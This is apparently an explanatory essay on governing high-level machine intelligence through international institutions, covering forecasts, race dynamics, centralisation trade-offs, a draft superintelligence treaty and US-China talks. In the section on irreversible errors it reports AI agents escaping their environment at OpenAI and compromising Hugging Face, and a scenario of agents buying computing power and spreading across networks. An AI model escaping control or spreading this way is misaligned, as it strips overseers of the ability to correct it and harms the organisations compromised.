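# Governing high-level machine intelligence through an international body

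## High-level machine intelligence, the race to build it and the six trade-offs

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a hypothetical stage of artificial intelligence at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. A handful of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are working towards it or something close to it. An accident or a monopoly in one country could harm all the others, so scholars and officials have asked since the late 2010s whether states should govern this work together, and through what kind of institution. States could give one organisation authority over all of it, divide authority among several bodies, as they do for the environment, or create no institution.

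In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) drew on the record of older international arrangements, mainly for trade and the environment, to identify six trade-offs between governing AI through one body and through many. Understanding these trade-offs first requires knowing what high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is, when it might arrive, and why a race to build it is a problem that states would find hard to solve individually.

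### What counts as HLMI

The definition of HLMI comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues, 2018), a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Grace and colleagues asked when the researchers expected HLMI, and defined it as arriving when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Cihon and colleagues adopted the same wording.

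This standard is demanding. "Every task" includes surgery and truck driving as well as office work, so a system that works only on a screen would not meet it, however capable. Nor would a machine that outperforms an accountant but costs ten times the accountant's salary. But no single machine has to do everything, and the machines only have to be able to do the work, even if nobody has deployed them.

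Superintelligence usually means a system far beyond the best human minds in nearly every field, whereas HLMI only has to outperform the people who now do the work. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a poll of four groups of experts from 2012 and 2013, who expected superintelligence to follow HLMI in less than 30 years. The gap could be far shorter, because machines that do every task better than people also do AI research better, and each generation could then speed up work on the next. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. If states design an institution for HLMI, it may therefore have little time before it has to deal with superintelligence.

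### When it might arrive

Researchers have surveyed their colleagues about HLMI for more than a decade, and the estimates have varied. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave it a 50% chance of arriving by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. Machine-learning researchers surveyed in late 2019 put the 50% date at 2060, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). The same team also resurveyed some of the people who had answered Grace and colleagues' questions a few years before. Their combined estimate had moved from 2062 to 2076, though the group was so small that the shift could be noise. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median in another survey was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 a year later.

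The most recent panel figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In April and May 2026, the institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records at predicting world events) about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year for it is 2050, with a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2039. The superforecasters' median year is 2047. The same people would presumably put HLMI later, because AGI as the survey defines it is easier to reach. The definition covers only non-physical work, and it allows the system to fail a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and cost up to five times as much as a human.

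Nobody can check a forecast of when HLMI will arrive until it does, so experts have no track record on that question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* treats this as the most serious weakness of expert surveys. Forecasts of nearer milestones can be checked, and experts have mostly expected those milestones too late. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and AI experts somewhat less, while the heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic. Experts badly underestimated progress in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had already solved hundreds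 of important open problems.

Even the spring 2026 panel's forecast was soon out of date. Its members expected that by the end of the year the best model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert three to four hours. A model passed the three-hour mark on 8 May, while the survey was still open.

By contrast, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on output or employment by now. Since HLMI depends on machines doing paid work more cheaply than people do, the lack of a large economic effect so far is a reason not to predict its date from benchmark scores alone.

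Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to automate every occupation only by 2116. The second date is 69 years later, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing.

The shortest forecasts are now only a year or two. In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used that estimate to predict that AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Both predictions assume that nobody deliberately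 slows down, and they exclude manual work, so they are not quite forecasts of HLMI. They also depend heavily on a single report. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the team's own model had put the odds of such a large acceleration below 4%. This is another case of a forecast being too slow, and also a reason to treat the new numbers with caution. The defensible range for HLMI probably runs from a few years to well past the middle of the century, and many treaty negotiations take longer than the low end of that range.

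### The race

In a development race, each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less on safety. Suppose two companies are close to HLMI, and each could spend six months testing its system for dangerous behaviour before going further. A company that skips the tests moves ahead and, if all goes well, keeps the benefits of being first. If its system does serious harm, everyone suffers, including the more careful company. Each company can see that the other faces the same incentive, and that its own caution adds little safety if its rival presses on. As a result, neither tests, even though both may prefer that both did. Game theorists have built formal models of this reasoning.

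The same reasoning holds between states. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI companies were themselves asking for outside restraint, while the Trump administration regarded slowing down as a danger of its own. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," a US Treasury official said. This argument assumes that the rival's choice is fixed. An international agreement tries to change that choice by making each side's restraint conditional on the other's, which works only if each side can check that the other is complying. Much of the debate over institutions is therefore about inspection and trust.

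### What sets HLMI apart

Most AI issues that cross borders are more ordinary than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Cihon and colleagues list, among others, the safety of self-driving cars, privacy, cybercrime, health applications and labour automation. HLMI differs from these in who can build it, who stands to gain, who understands it, and how much harm a mistake would do.

Few organisations could build high-level machine intelligence. Cihon and colleagues observed that the supply of computing power and machine-learning expertise was already highly concentrated in 2020. An agreement would therefore need very few parties to cover most of the dangerous work, but any one of them could wreck it by staying out.

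States also have very unequal stakes. A state that hosts a leading developer would give up a possible lead over every rival, while a state without one would give up almost nothing and might gain a say. Cihon and colleagues cite the legal scholar Colin Picker's finding that centralised rules for a new technology are hard to establish when a few states have clearly unequal stakes in it, or when states know much less about it than industry does. They judged that AI met both conditions.

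The balance of knowledge has, if anything, tilted further towards companies. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* reports that almost 70% of respondents expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful nonstate actors by 2035. At the June 2026 summit of the Group of Seven (G7) large democracies, the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and Mistral discussed AI governance with world leaders. An international body would have to learn much of what it knows from the firms it supervises. The survey's respondents named regulatory capture, in which firms come to steer the body that supervises them, as one of their top concerns.

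An error in governing HLMI might also be irreversible. A bad rule on self-driving cars can be amended after it causes deaths, but with HLMI there may be no such chance. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who now sees a "meaningful risk" of a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". How that might happen is still guesswork, though less so than it was. Axios describes an incident in which AI agents escaped their intended environment at OpenAI and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after which OpenAI paused parts of its development work. People regained control that time. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has sketched a scenario in which they might not, because agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread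 across networks. Specialists disagree about how likely such an outcome is. Even a modest probability matters for the design of an institution, because international regulation usually begins weakly and tightens after each accident, which works only if people can recover from the accident.

### Regimes, and degrees of centralisation

In international relations, a regime is the set of principles, norms, rules and procedures that states expect one another to follow in some area. Some regimes have a headquarters and staff, while others are little more than a shared habit. A regime complex is a network of three or more regimes that deal with the same issue, have overlapping members and at least sometimes interfere with one another. Fragmentation occurs when a patchwork of bodies with different scopes, different members and often different rules governs an issue. Centralisation is the degree to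 which a single body governs the issue.

The last definition makes centralisation a matter of degree. World trade is highly centralised under the World Trade Organization (WTO), though regional and bilateral treaties remain. Environmental policy is not centralised. Hundreds of agreements cover it, and their members have no obligation to defer to the United Nations Environment Programme when two agreements overlap or compete. No issue is completely centralised or completely decentralised, and none will be without a world government.

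AI governance in 2020 was largely fragmented. Cihon and colleagues found activity at the International Labour Organization, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the bodies for shipping, aviation and technical standards, as well as in talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva. States had founded most of these bodies for other purposes, and many had no effective means of enforcement. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, but the United States vetoed it at the G7 the following year, and the negotiations moved to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. No international law clearly covered HLMI.

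A central body for HLMI would not have to govern the rest of AI. Cihon and colleagues suggest that a central body could take on high-risk matters, such as advanced military uses and HLMI, or could control an input like large-scale computing hardware. Self-driving cars and medical software could stay under existing arrangements. So a person can consistently favour one body for HLMI and many separate ones for everything else. Some of the disagreement over "centralising AI" arises because people are thinking of different parts of AI.

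### The six trade-offs

Of the six considerations Cihon and colleagues discuss, two favour centralisation, two count against it, and two depend on how states design the body.

| Consideration | Which way it leans | Historical case |
|---|---|---|
| Political power | For centralisation | Environmental treaties steer clear of trade measures for fear of a clash with the WTO |
| Efficiency and participation | For centralisation | Hundreds of environmental agreements, each with its own demands on members |
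| Slowness and brittleness | Against centralisation | 19 countries agreed tariff cuts in 8 months in 1947; a round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months |
| Breadth against depth | Against centralisation | Negotiators weakened the 2015 Paris climate agreement so that the United States could join |
| Forum shopping | Depends on design | Rich states moved intellectual property talks to forums they preferred; campaigners left a stalled forum and won a landmine ban |
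| Policy coordination | Depends on design | Separate trade agreements grew together into the WTO, but only after decades |

*Political power.* Authority carries more weight with states and competing organisations when one body holds it than when it is divided among many. A strong body could also study where the technology is heading and act on its findings across the whole field, while a weak one could only report them.

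*Efficiency and participation.* Fragmentation costs money, and the burden is heaviest for those with the fewest resources. Lawyers speak of "treaty congestion" when agreements on related subjects pile up. Each agreement has its own secretariat, meetings and reporting forms, so staff repeat work already done in other offices, and every member state must send people to each forum and monitor and report for each body separately. A large foreign ministry can manage this, but civil society groups and poor states with few diplomats have to choose which meetings to miss.

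Dividing AI governance among several bodies adds a further cost, because each body needs machine-learning specialists, whom companies also want and can pay better. A single organisation could hire one good team. For HLMI, though, I doubt the savings would affect the choice much, because a few duplicate secretariats cost little compared with what is at stake. The argument about participation is stronger, because HLMI would also affect states with no AI industry, and they could take part in one body more easily than in many. Cihon and colleagues add that company experts will attend in any case, and that capture becomes more likely when no critical outsiders can afford to attend with them.

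*Slowness and brittleness.* Large organisations take years to negotiate, and AI may have changed by the time they open. Once open, they can be brittle, failing when circumstances change because they cannot adapt. If a single body handles every issue, its failure affects all of them, and a public collapse could discredit better proposals for years. Review dates, expiry clauses and modular rules can reduce these risks. The Institute for Law & AI's *Architectures of Global AI Governance*, a summary of a later book on the subject, argues that many approaches, centralised or not, will prove too static unless they adapt to changes in AI, international law and politics.

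One trade-off is between breadth, which is how many states take part in an agreement, and depth, which is how strict its rules are. Agreements with more members usually have weaker rules. Every treaty faces this trade-off, but it most hurts a central body, whose purpose is to bind all states to meaningful rules.

Through *forum shopping*, states and companies can pick the institution that suits them, abandon one that doesn't, found a new one, or play several off against each other. Powerful actors do this best. Forum shopping can restart a stalled negotiation or weaken a serious one, and a single body limits it only as long as the important states remain members.

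*Policy coordination.* A single organisation can stop its departments from issuing contradictory rules. Separate organisations can try out different approaches, and they sometimes avoid contradictions by talking to each other, though they may not manage it in time.

Cihon and colleagues find two trade-offs in favour of centralisation, two against and two undecided, but they don't weight them, so the count can't settle the question. The weights matter because slowness, for example, may be tolerable for medical software but fatal for HLMI. They argue from cases that illustrate each point rather than comparing a full sample of centralised and fragmented regimes, and in none of the cases did one side expect to win a decisive lead by moving first. They also acknowledge that the WTO, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund had American support from the beginning, and that the strength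 of these institutions may simply reflect American power. If so, copying their structure without that support would achieve little.

They therefore conclude that the outcome depends on the exact design of the central body. A good one that covers a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but locking in a bad one could be "a fate worse than fragmentation". They also recommend monitoring fragmentation, which will probably persist for now, to see whether the existing bodies are organising themselves or leaving gaps. *Fragmentation and the Future*, a journal version of the paper, repeats both recommendations, also draws on security regimes, and applies the trade-offs to the potential development of HLMI.

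People who accept all six trade-offs still reach different conclusions. Some want one strong central body with the authority to enforce binding rules on every state and company able to build HLMI. Others would start with the leading powers, because they think a few of them form a critical mass (the smallest group whose agreement would change the outcome) and the rest can join later. Others prefer many overlapping institutions, so that several bodies can experiment and correct one another, and the rest can continue if one fails. Opponents of international control doubt that rivals would keep to any such agreement, or fear the power of a body strong enough to enforce it.

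## The case for one strong central body

The argument for a single strong authority over high-level machine intelligence, and over the superintelligence that may follow it, has four steps. First, one unsafe system anywhere could harm everyone. Second, no developer can slow down alone. Third, only shared limits that outsiders can check will remove each developer's fear that a rival will overtake it. Fourth, only a single authority can set, check and update those limits without leaving gaps.

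The most detailed case for one strong central body comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by four of its staff (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), argues for such a body and includes a draft treaty to put the idea into practice.

### Testing the four steps

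Scher and colleagues argue that a superintelligence escaping control "cannot be allowed to happen even once". By contrast, the world has so far survived the partial failure of nuclear treaties, which kept the number of nuclear-armed states down but did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from building the bomb. They base their argument mostly on expert opinion. In a 2023 survey, 38% of researchers at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, put the chance of catastrophe at 20% that year. In June 2026 the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that the technology could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users", according to *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, a page from the UN's information centre for Western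 Europe (UNRIC).

The usual reply is that societies adapt to dangerous technologies by building defences. If hospitals and power grids can harden their systems as fast as attackers improve, one unsafe system would cause a bad accident but not a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that some attacks, possibly including biological ones, cost far less than the defence against them, and that attackers may be ahead for a time even where defenders eventually win. They call it "overwhelmingly likely" that at least one technology favouring attackers will appear, but they offer no estimate to support this judgement. The surveys show that many researchers take the danger seriously, but not that one unsafe system anywhere would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

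Scher and colleagues write, "If only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence." They estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that left everyone else free might last a couple of years. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, similarly called voluntary restraint "nowhere near sufficient" in an open letter, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’: Türk* (2026). A developer can slow down alone to some extent, since a company with a six-month lead can spend some of it on testing. But it can delay the arrival of dangerous systems only by about the length of its lead, and that limit is enough to support the argument for a central body.

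The third step requires checks because promises would not be enough. Scher and colleagues predict that China "will assume the U.S. is hiding chips" and that the United States will assume the same of China. Checks would reduce that fear but not remove it. Scher and colleagues concede that as long as AI chips stay in working data centres, a state that openly broke the agreement might build superintelligence before others could stop it. Dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could give other states a decade or more of warning, but they judged a more permissive plan easier to adopt. Leaders who suspected a secret project abroad might still abandon the agreement and try to build first, so this step holds only if inspectors can catch cheating early.

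The case for a single authority depends on how quickly limits go out of date. On past trends, better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. A limit on computation would therefore have to fall a hundredfold in a little over four years to keep the same capability out of reach. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the requirement about sevenfold by itself. A single authority with one technical staff could change all the rules together. If separate bodies handled training limits, chip tracking and research restrictions, any of them could fall behind and leave developers a way around the rules.

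That is plausible, but Scher and colleagues don't test it against the alternative of several bodies that coordinate well, and their own design is less centralised than the argument implies. It centralises "only those few functions which must be centralized" and leaves much of the checking to American and Chinese intelligence agencies. They also expect separate agreements to cover different parts of the draft, as happened with nuclear weapons. Their reasoning makes a much stronger case for one authority to set and revise the limits than for one authority to do everything.

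The argument depends most on its first premise. The world could tolerate some gaps between institutions if it could recover from an unsafe system, but otherwise almost any gap is too wide, and even a weak argument for a single authority becomes hard to dismiss. Much of the disagreement about institutions is about whether the world could recover.

### An inspectorate, a licensing authority or a ban

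Calls for a "nuclear-style agency" can refer to three quite different bodies.

| Body | Powers | Membership | Trigger for action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectorate | Collects declarations, inspects sites and reports violations, but cannot itself stop a project | As many states as possible, each opening its own facilities | A mismatch between what a state declared and what inspectors find |
| Licensing authority | Grants, refuses or withdraws permission to train or release a system | States that host developers, plus large markets and chip suppliers that can shut out unlicensed firms | An application, which every project above a set size must make |
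| Enforcer of a ban | Forbids superintelligence whatever safeguards a developer offers, and can order closures and call for sanctions | Every state able to build it, with pressure on those that stay out | Credible evidence of forbidden work anywhere, including in non-member states |

The model for the inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA does not license reactors, and the rule against new nuclear-armed states comes from a separate agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Someone who wants AI treated "like nuclear weapons" may therefore mean inspection, prohibition or both.

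In May 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote that superintelligence would probably need something like the IAEA. Their proposed agency would inspect and audit the largest projects, but it could also restrict the release of those projects' systems, which is closer to licensing. UN Secretary-General António Guterres expressed support for an IAEA-like body the same year, as *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) noted.

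In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the UN Security Council for something milder. He appeared with Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, a day after President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) says the three called for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. An inspectorate would need all of these, but none gives an outsider the right to enter a data centre. Guterres has kept more of the 2023 idea. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that in November he urged states to agree on common baselines for the most advanced systems and to work towards a multilateral framework with independent oversight.

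Ivonne A-Baki, an Ecuadorian and Lebanese diplomat whom Tonga nominated to succeed him, has gone further, at least in her choice of comparison. She called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons, according to AFP's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026). In a fuller version on the Lithuanian news site Lrytas, *Kandidatė į JT vadoves* (2026), she argued that the United States and China must agree on the technology's future. Her comparison leaves open which kind of body she wants, and she may never be in a position to propose one. In early December the Security Council still could not agree on a successor, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026).

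The same ambiguity affects *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), an appeal by Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the international chemical weapons inspectorate. It argues that the world has governed global risks before, "from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases", and must now do so for AI. Those two precedents differ greatly, because the IAEA sends inspectors, while the World Health Organization mostly advises and coordinates, and cannot enter a country without its consent.

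Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, advocates licensing. He wants companies to prove that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it. Each country would run its own scheme and bar companies that fail to prove this from its market. A single large country could start without waiting for a treaty. However, national licensing offices would apply different standards, and a central authority would close such gaps.

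Nobody can reliably predict what a system will be able to do before its developer trains it, so a central licensing office would have to judge applications by indirect signs, such as the amount of computation and the methods the developer plans to use. Besides licences, Aguirre demands a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, above all AI that improves itself.

Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, urged governments in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) to "act now to prohibit superintelligence" instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Three years earlier he co-wrote *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, which proposed forbidding development above a worldwide limit on computing power. In late 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a statement supporting a prohibition until there is strong public support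 and "broad scientific consensus" that developers can proceed safely. Türk has called for agreed international red lines, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, but these would amount to a ban only if some institution could find and stop those who cross them.

### The draft treaty on superintelligence

The fifteen-article treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues combines all three bodies. Article I commits members not to build superintelligence or do anything that brings it materially closer, because nobody knows where the point of no return lies. Article II defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that, so the article also establishes a presumption that unauthorised training above the treaty's limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer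 intended.

The limits are in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. Article IV sorts training into bands:

- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer must first disclose its code and data and may use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree in writing.
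- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the treaty prohibits training, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. For further training of an existing model, the prohibition starts at 10²³.

The middle band is in effect a licensing system inside a ban. The upper limit is strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than ten times as much computation as the limit allows, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026). With current methods, the limit would almost certainly rule out HLMI too. People could still use existing models.

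Articles V to VII create the inspectorate. Owners of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move it into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running continuously would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small laboratory could not easily break the ban secretly. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory onwards, and any facility whose work they could not verify would have to close.

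Articles VIII and IX restrict research itself, including work on more efficient training, better AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea", but include them because ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous if methods kept improving threefold a year. Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep in touch with many of them.

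Under Article III, an Executive Council governs the agreement by consensus, and its only initial members are the United States and China. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work and proposes changes to the limits. Its director can tighten them at once in an emergency, but after thirty days the Council must approve the change. Other states attend a review conference every three years and may suggest amendments, which the Council may ignore. Cihon and colleagues listed easier participation as an advantage of a central body, but under this draft small states would have only one institution to follow and no vote in it.

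Article X allows inspections of suspected secret sites, and the host state must admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the Council must approve each inspection unanimously, so the United States or China could veto one on its own territory. The two powers would instead depend on their own intelligence services, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to those services.

Under Article XII, any member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may take action, including force, even against a state that never joined. Outside emergencies, it must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that it may sabotage, seize or bomb the facilities, provided it explains its reasons publicly and stops once the threat has gone. Individual states decide whether to use force without needing prior authorisation, and the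 central body's Council reviews their actions afterwards. Under Article XV, a state that leaves the treaty must give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it can still be targeted after it leaves.

Scher and colleagues accept that the plan has serious drawbacks. It would forgo useful AI, give up the American lead and provide governments with tools they could use for surveillance. They consider the race worse even on that last point, because it might leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. They admit that governments do not yet want such a treaty. They suggest starting with a joint American and Chinese pledge not to use AI for purposes such as attacks on critical infrastructure, then requiring advance notice of large training runs, and only later setting binding limits.

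Delay weakens the plan because the plan controls how developers train models, not how people use them. It can work only if no existing model could cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that there was still time, but the acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic a year later makes that less certain. If it is too late, states would also have to control the use of existing models, which Scher and colleagues expect to be more intrusive.

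## The case for starting with the leading powers

If time is short, negotiators can move faster by inviting fewer states. Supporters of this "critical mass" approach argue that the states that can build HLMI, or stop others from building it, should agree among themselves first and admit everyone else later. The draft treaty on superintelligence is similar in that only the United States and China would sit on its Executive Council at first. But it would include the full set of rules from the beginning, whereas supporters of a critical mass would accept a narrower agreement, provided it binds the states whose conduct matters most.

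### Why a few states might be enough

Most of the companies close to HLMI are American or Chinese. A rule that binds the United States and China would therefore cover nearly all the dangerous work, even if no other state adopted it.

The critical mass of states depends on the outcome they want. Two states would be enough for a pause of a couple of years, which Scher and colleagues think is possible, but a longer delay would also need the states closest behind them.

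The leading powers can also be identified by their control of hardware. Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, point out that the supply chain for AI has several chokepoints. The Dutch company ASML sells machines that chipmakers need for the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of those chips. A group containing the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea could deny the best hardware to almost anyone, including China. Such a group would put pressure on Beijing, while a group that includes China would need Beijing's consent, so a plan to start with "the leading powers" has to choose between the two or find a way to combine them.

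Small groups also have less to negotiate. Two parties have one relationship to manage, the 21 members of the Group of Twenty (G20) have 210, and the 193 members of the United Nations have more than 18,000. In the tariff talks that Cihon and colleagues compare, the round with far more countries took much longer, but it also covered services and intellectual property, so the number of parties can't explain the whole difference. A small group can also be slow if its members are enemies. The United States and the Soviet Union, negotiating alone, took two and a half years to reach their first agreement limiting nuclear missiles, in 1972.

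Finally, a small group can adopt stricter rules than a universal body that decides by consensus, because it can leave out the least willing member, who would otherwise set the rules. Cihon and colleagues expect that a central body will probably have to restrict its membership "to have teeth". They think a critical-mass approach might achieve both strict rules and wide participation, and note that the successful regimes for trade and the ozone layer took in members and tightened their rules over time.

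An approach that scholars proposed for military AI could also get reluctant powers started on governing high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). States would negotiate separate treaties on testing standards, liability and how armed forces may use autonomous weapons, instead of one comprehensive agreement. A state that rejected one treaty, such as a limit on training HLMI, might still ratify another, such as a requirement to report accidents. The drawback is that states may sign only the treaties that require little of them.

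### An agreement between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have begun with some of those less demanding parts. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported on 24 September that they had just held talks on AI, while President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. At a summit in Washington that week, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold another round of talks by November. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though some experts thought the new working groups could stop problems from escalating.

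The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is misleading because Trump, who dislikes the term AI, uses "super intelligence" for the whole technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, and the American text has "SI incidents" where the Chinese one has "AI incidents". The name therefore commits neither side to anything about systems far beyond the best human minds.

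On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the agenda for AI talks between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would share testing methods and warn each other directly of serious incidents. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the warning channel or what would happen after an alert.

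Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The clearest result was on weapons, where Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi and President Biden had agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so the new promise covers more decisions. It may also be looser, because an officer who spends only a few seconds approving a machine's list of targets is still involved in the decision.

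BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and said the leaders discussed superintelligence without going into what it means. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared the same day. The two reports are compatible if Trump objects to global rules but tolerates bilateral ones. That would help the case for starting with two powers. However, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

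Washington has meanwhile used its hold over hardware, tightening restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the improved relationship. The curbs may give American negotiators something to trade, but they also give Chinese leaders a reason to suspect that talk of safety is meant to keep China behind.

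None of the announced measures limits what either country may train or lets one side inspect the other. Supporters of a gradual approach can point to the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow set up their hotline and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in the summer of 1963. But their first limits on missiles came nine years later. That pace might be fast enough if HLMI is decades away, but it would be too slow if the shortest forecasts are right.

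### A compact among major economies

A wider group would bring in states that have large markets, skilled researchers or parts of the chip supply chain, and would still be far smaller than the United Nations. Britain has proposed one. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November, Andy Burnham promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. It would have four guardrails:

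- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks with governments and the public, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, is to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham wants states to agree the compact during the British presidency. He has also offered the institute's expertise to other countries and AI companies.

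The guardrails describe results but not how to achieve them. The third comes closest to inspection, but Burnham has not said who would choose the experts or what would happen if a developer refused to admit them. None of the four limits computing power or bans any kind of system, although he warned that AI able to build its successors without human control is bringing the world to a "dangerous tipping point". The G20 has no inspectors and its leaders' declarations are not treaties, so the compact would depend on national governments to make it law.

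*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails but needs both the United States and China on board. This is the critical-mass argument applied to the compact, which without those two countries would mostly bind states whose companies are not close to HLMI. Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations on all sides, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). The United States looks harder to persuade than China, because Trump has called warnings of an existential danger a "HOAX" while Xi has asked for cooperation on safety.

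If the two largest powers refuse for now, the others can still prepare. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends drafting treaty frameworks and modular agreements in advance, so that governments can adopt them quickly when a crisis makes them willing. This is sensible and takes few resources. Relying on it as the main strategy for HLMI is a gamble, because it works only if the first crisis is bad enough to change minds in Washington and Beijing but mild enough to leave time for a treaty.

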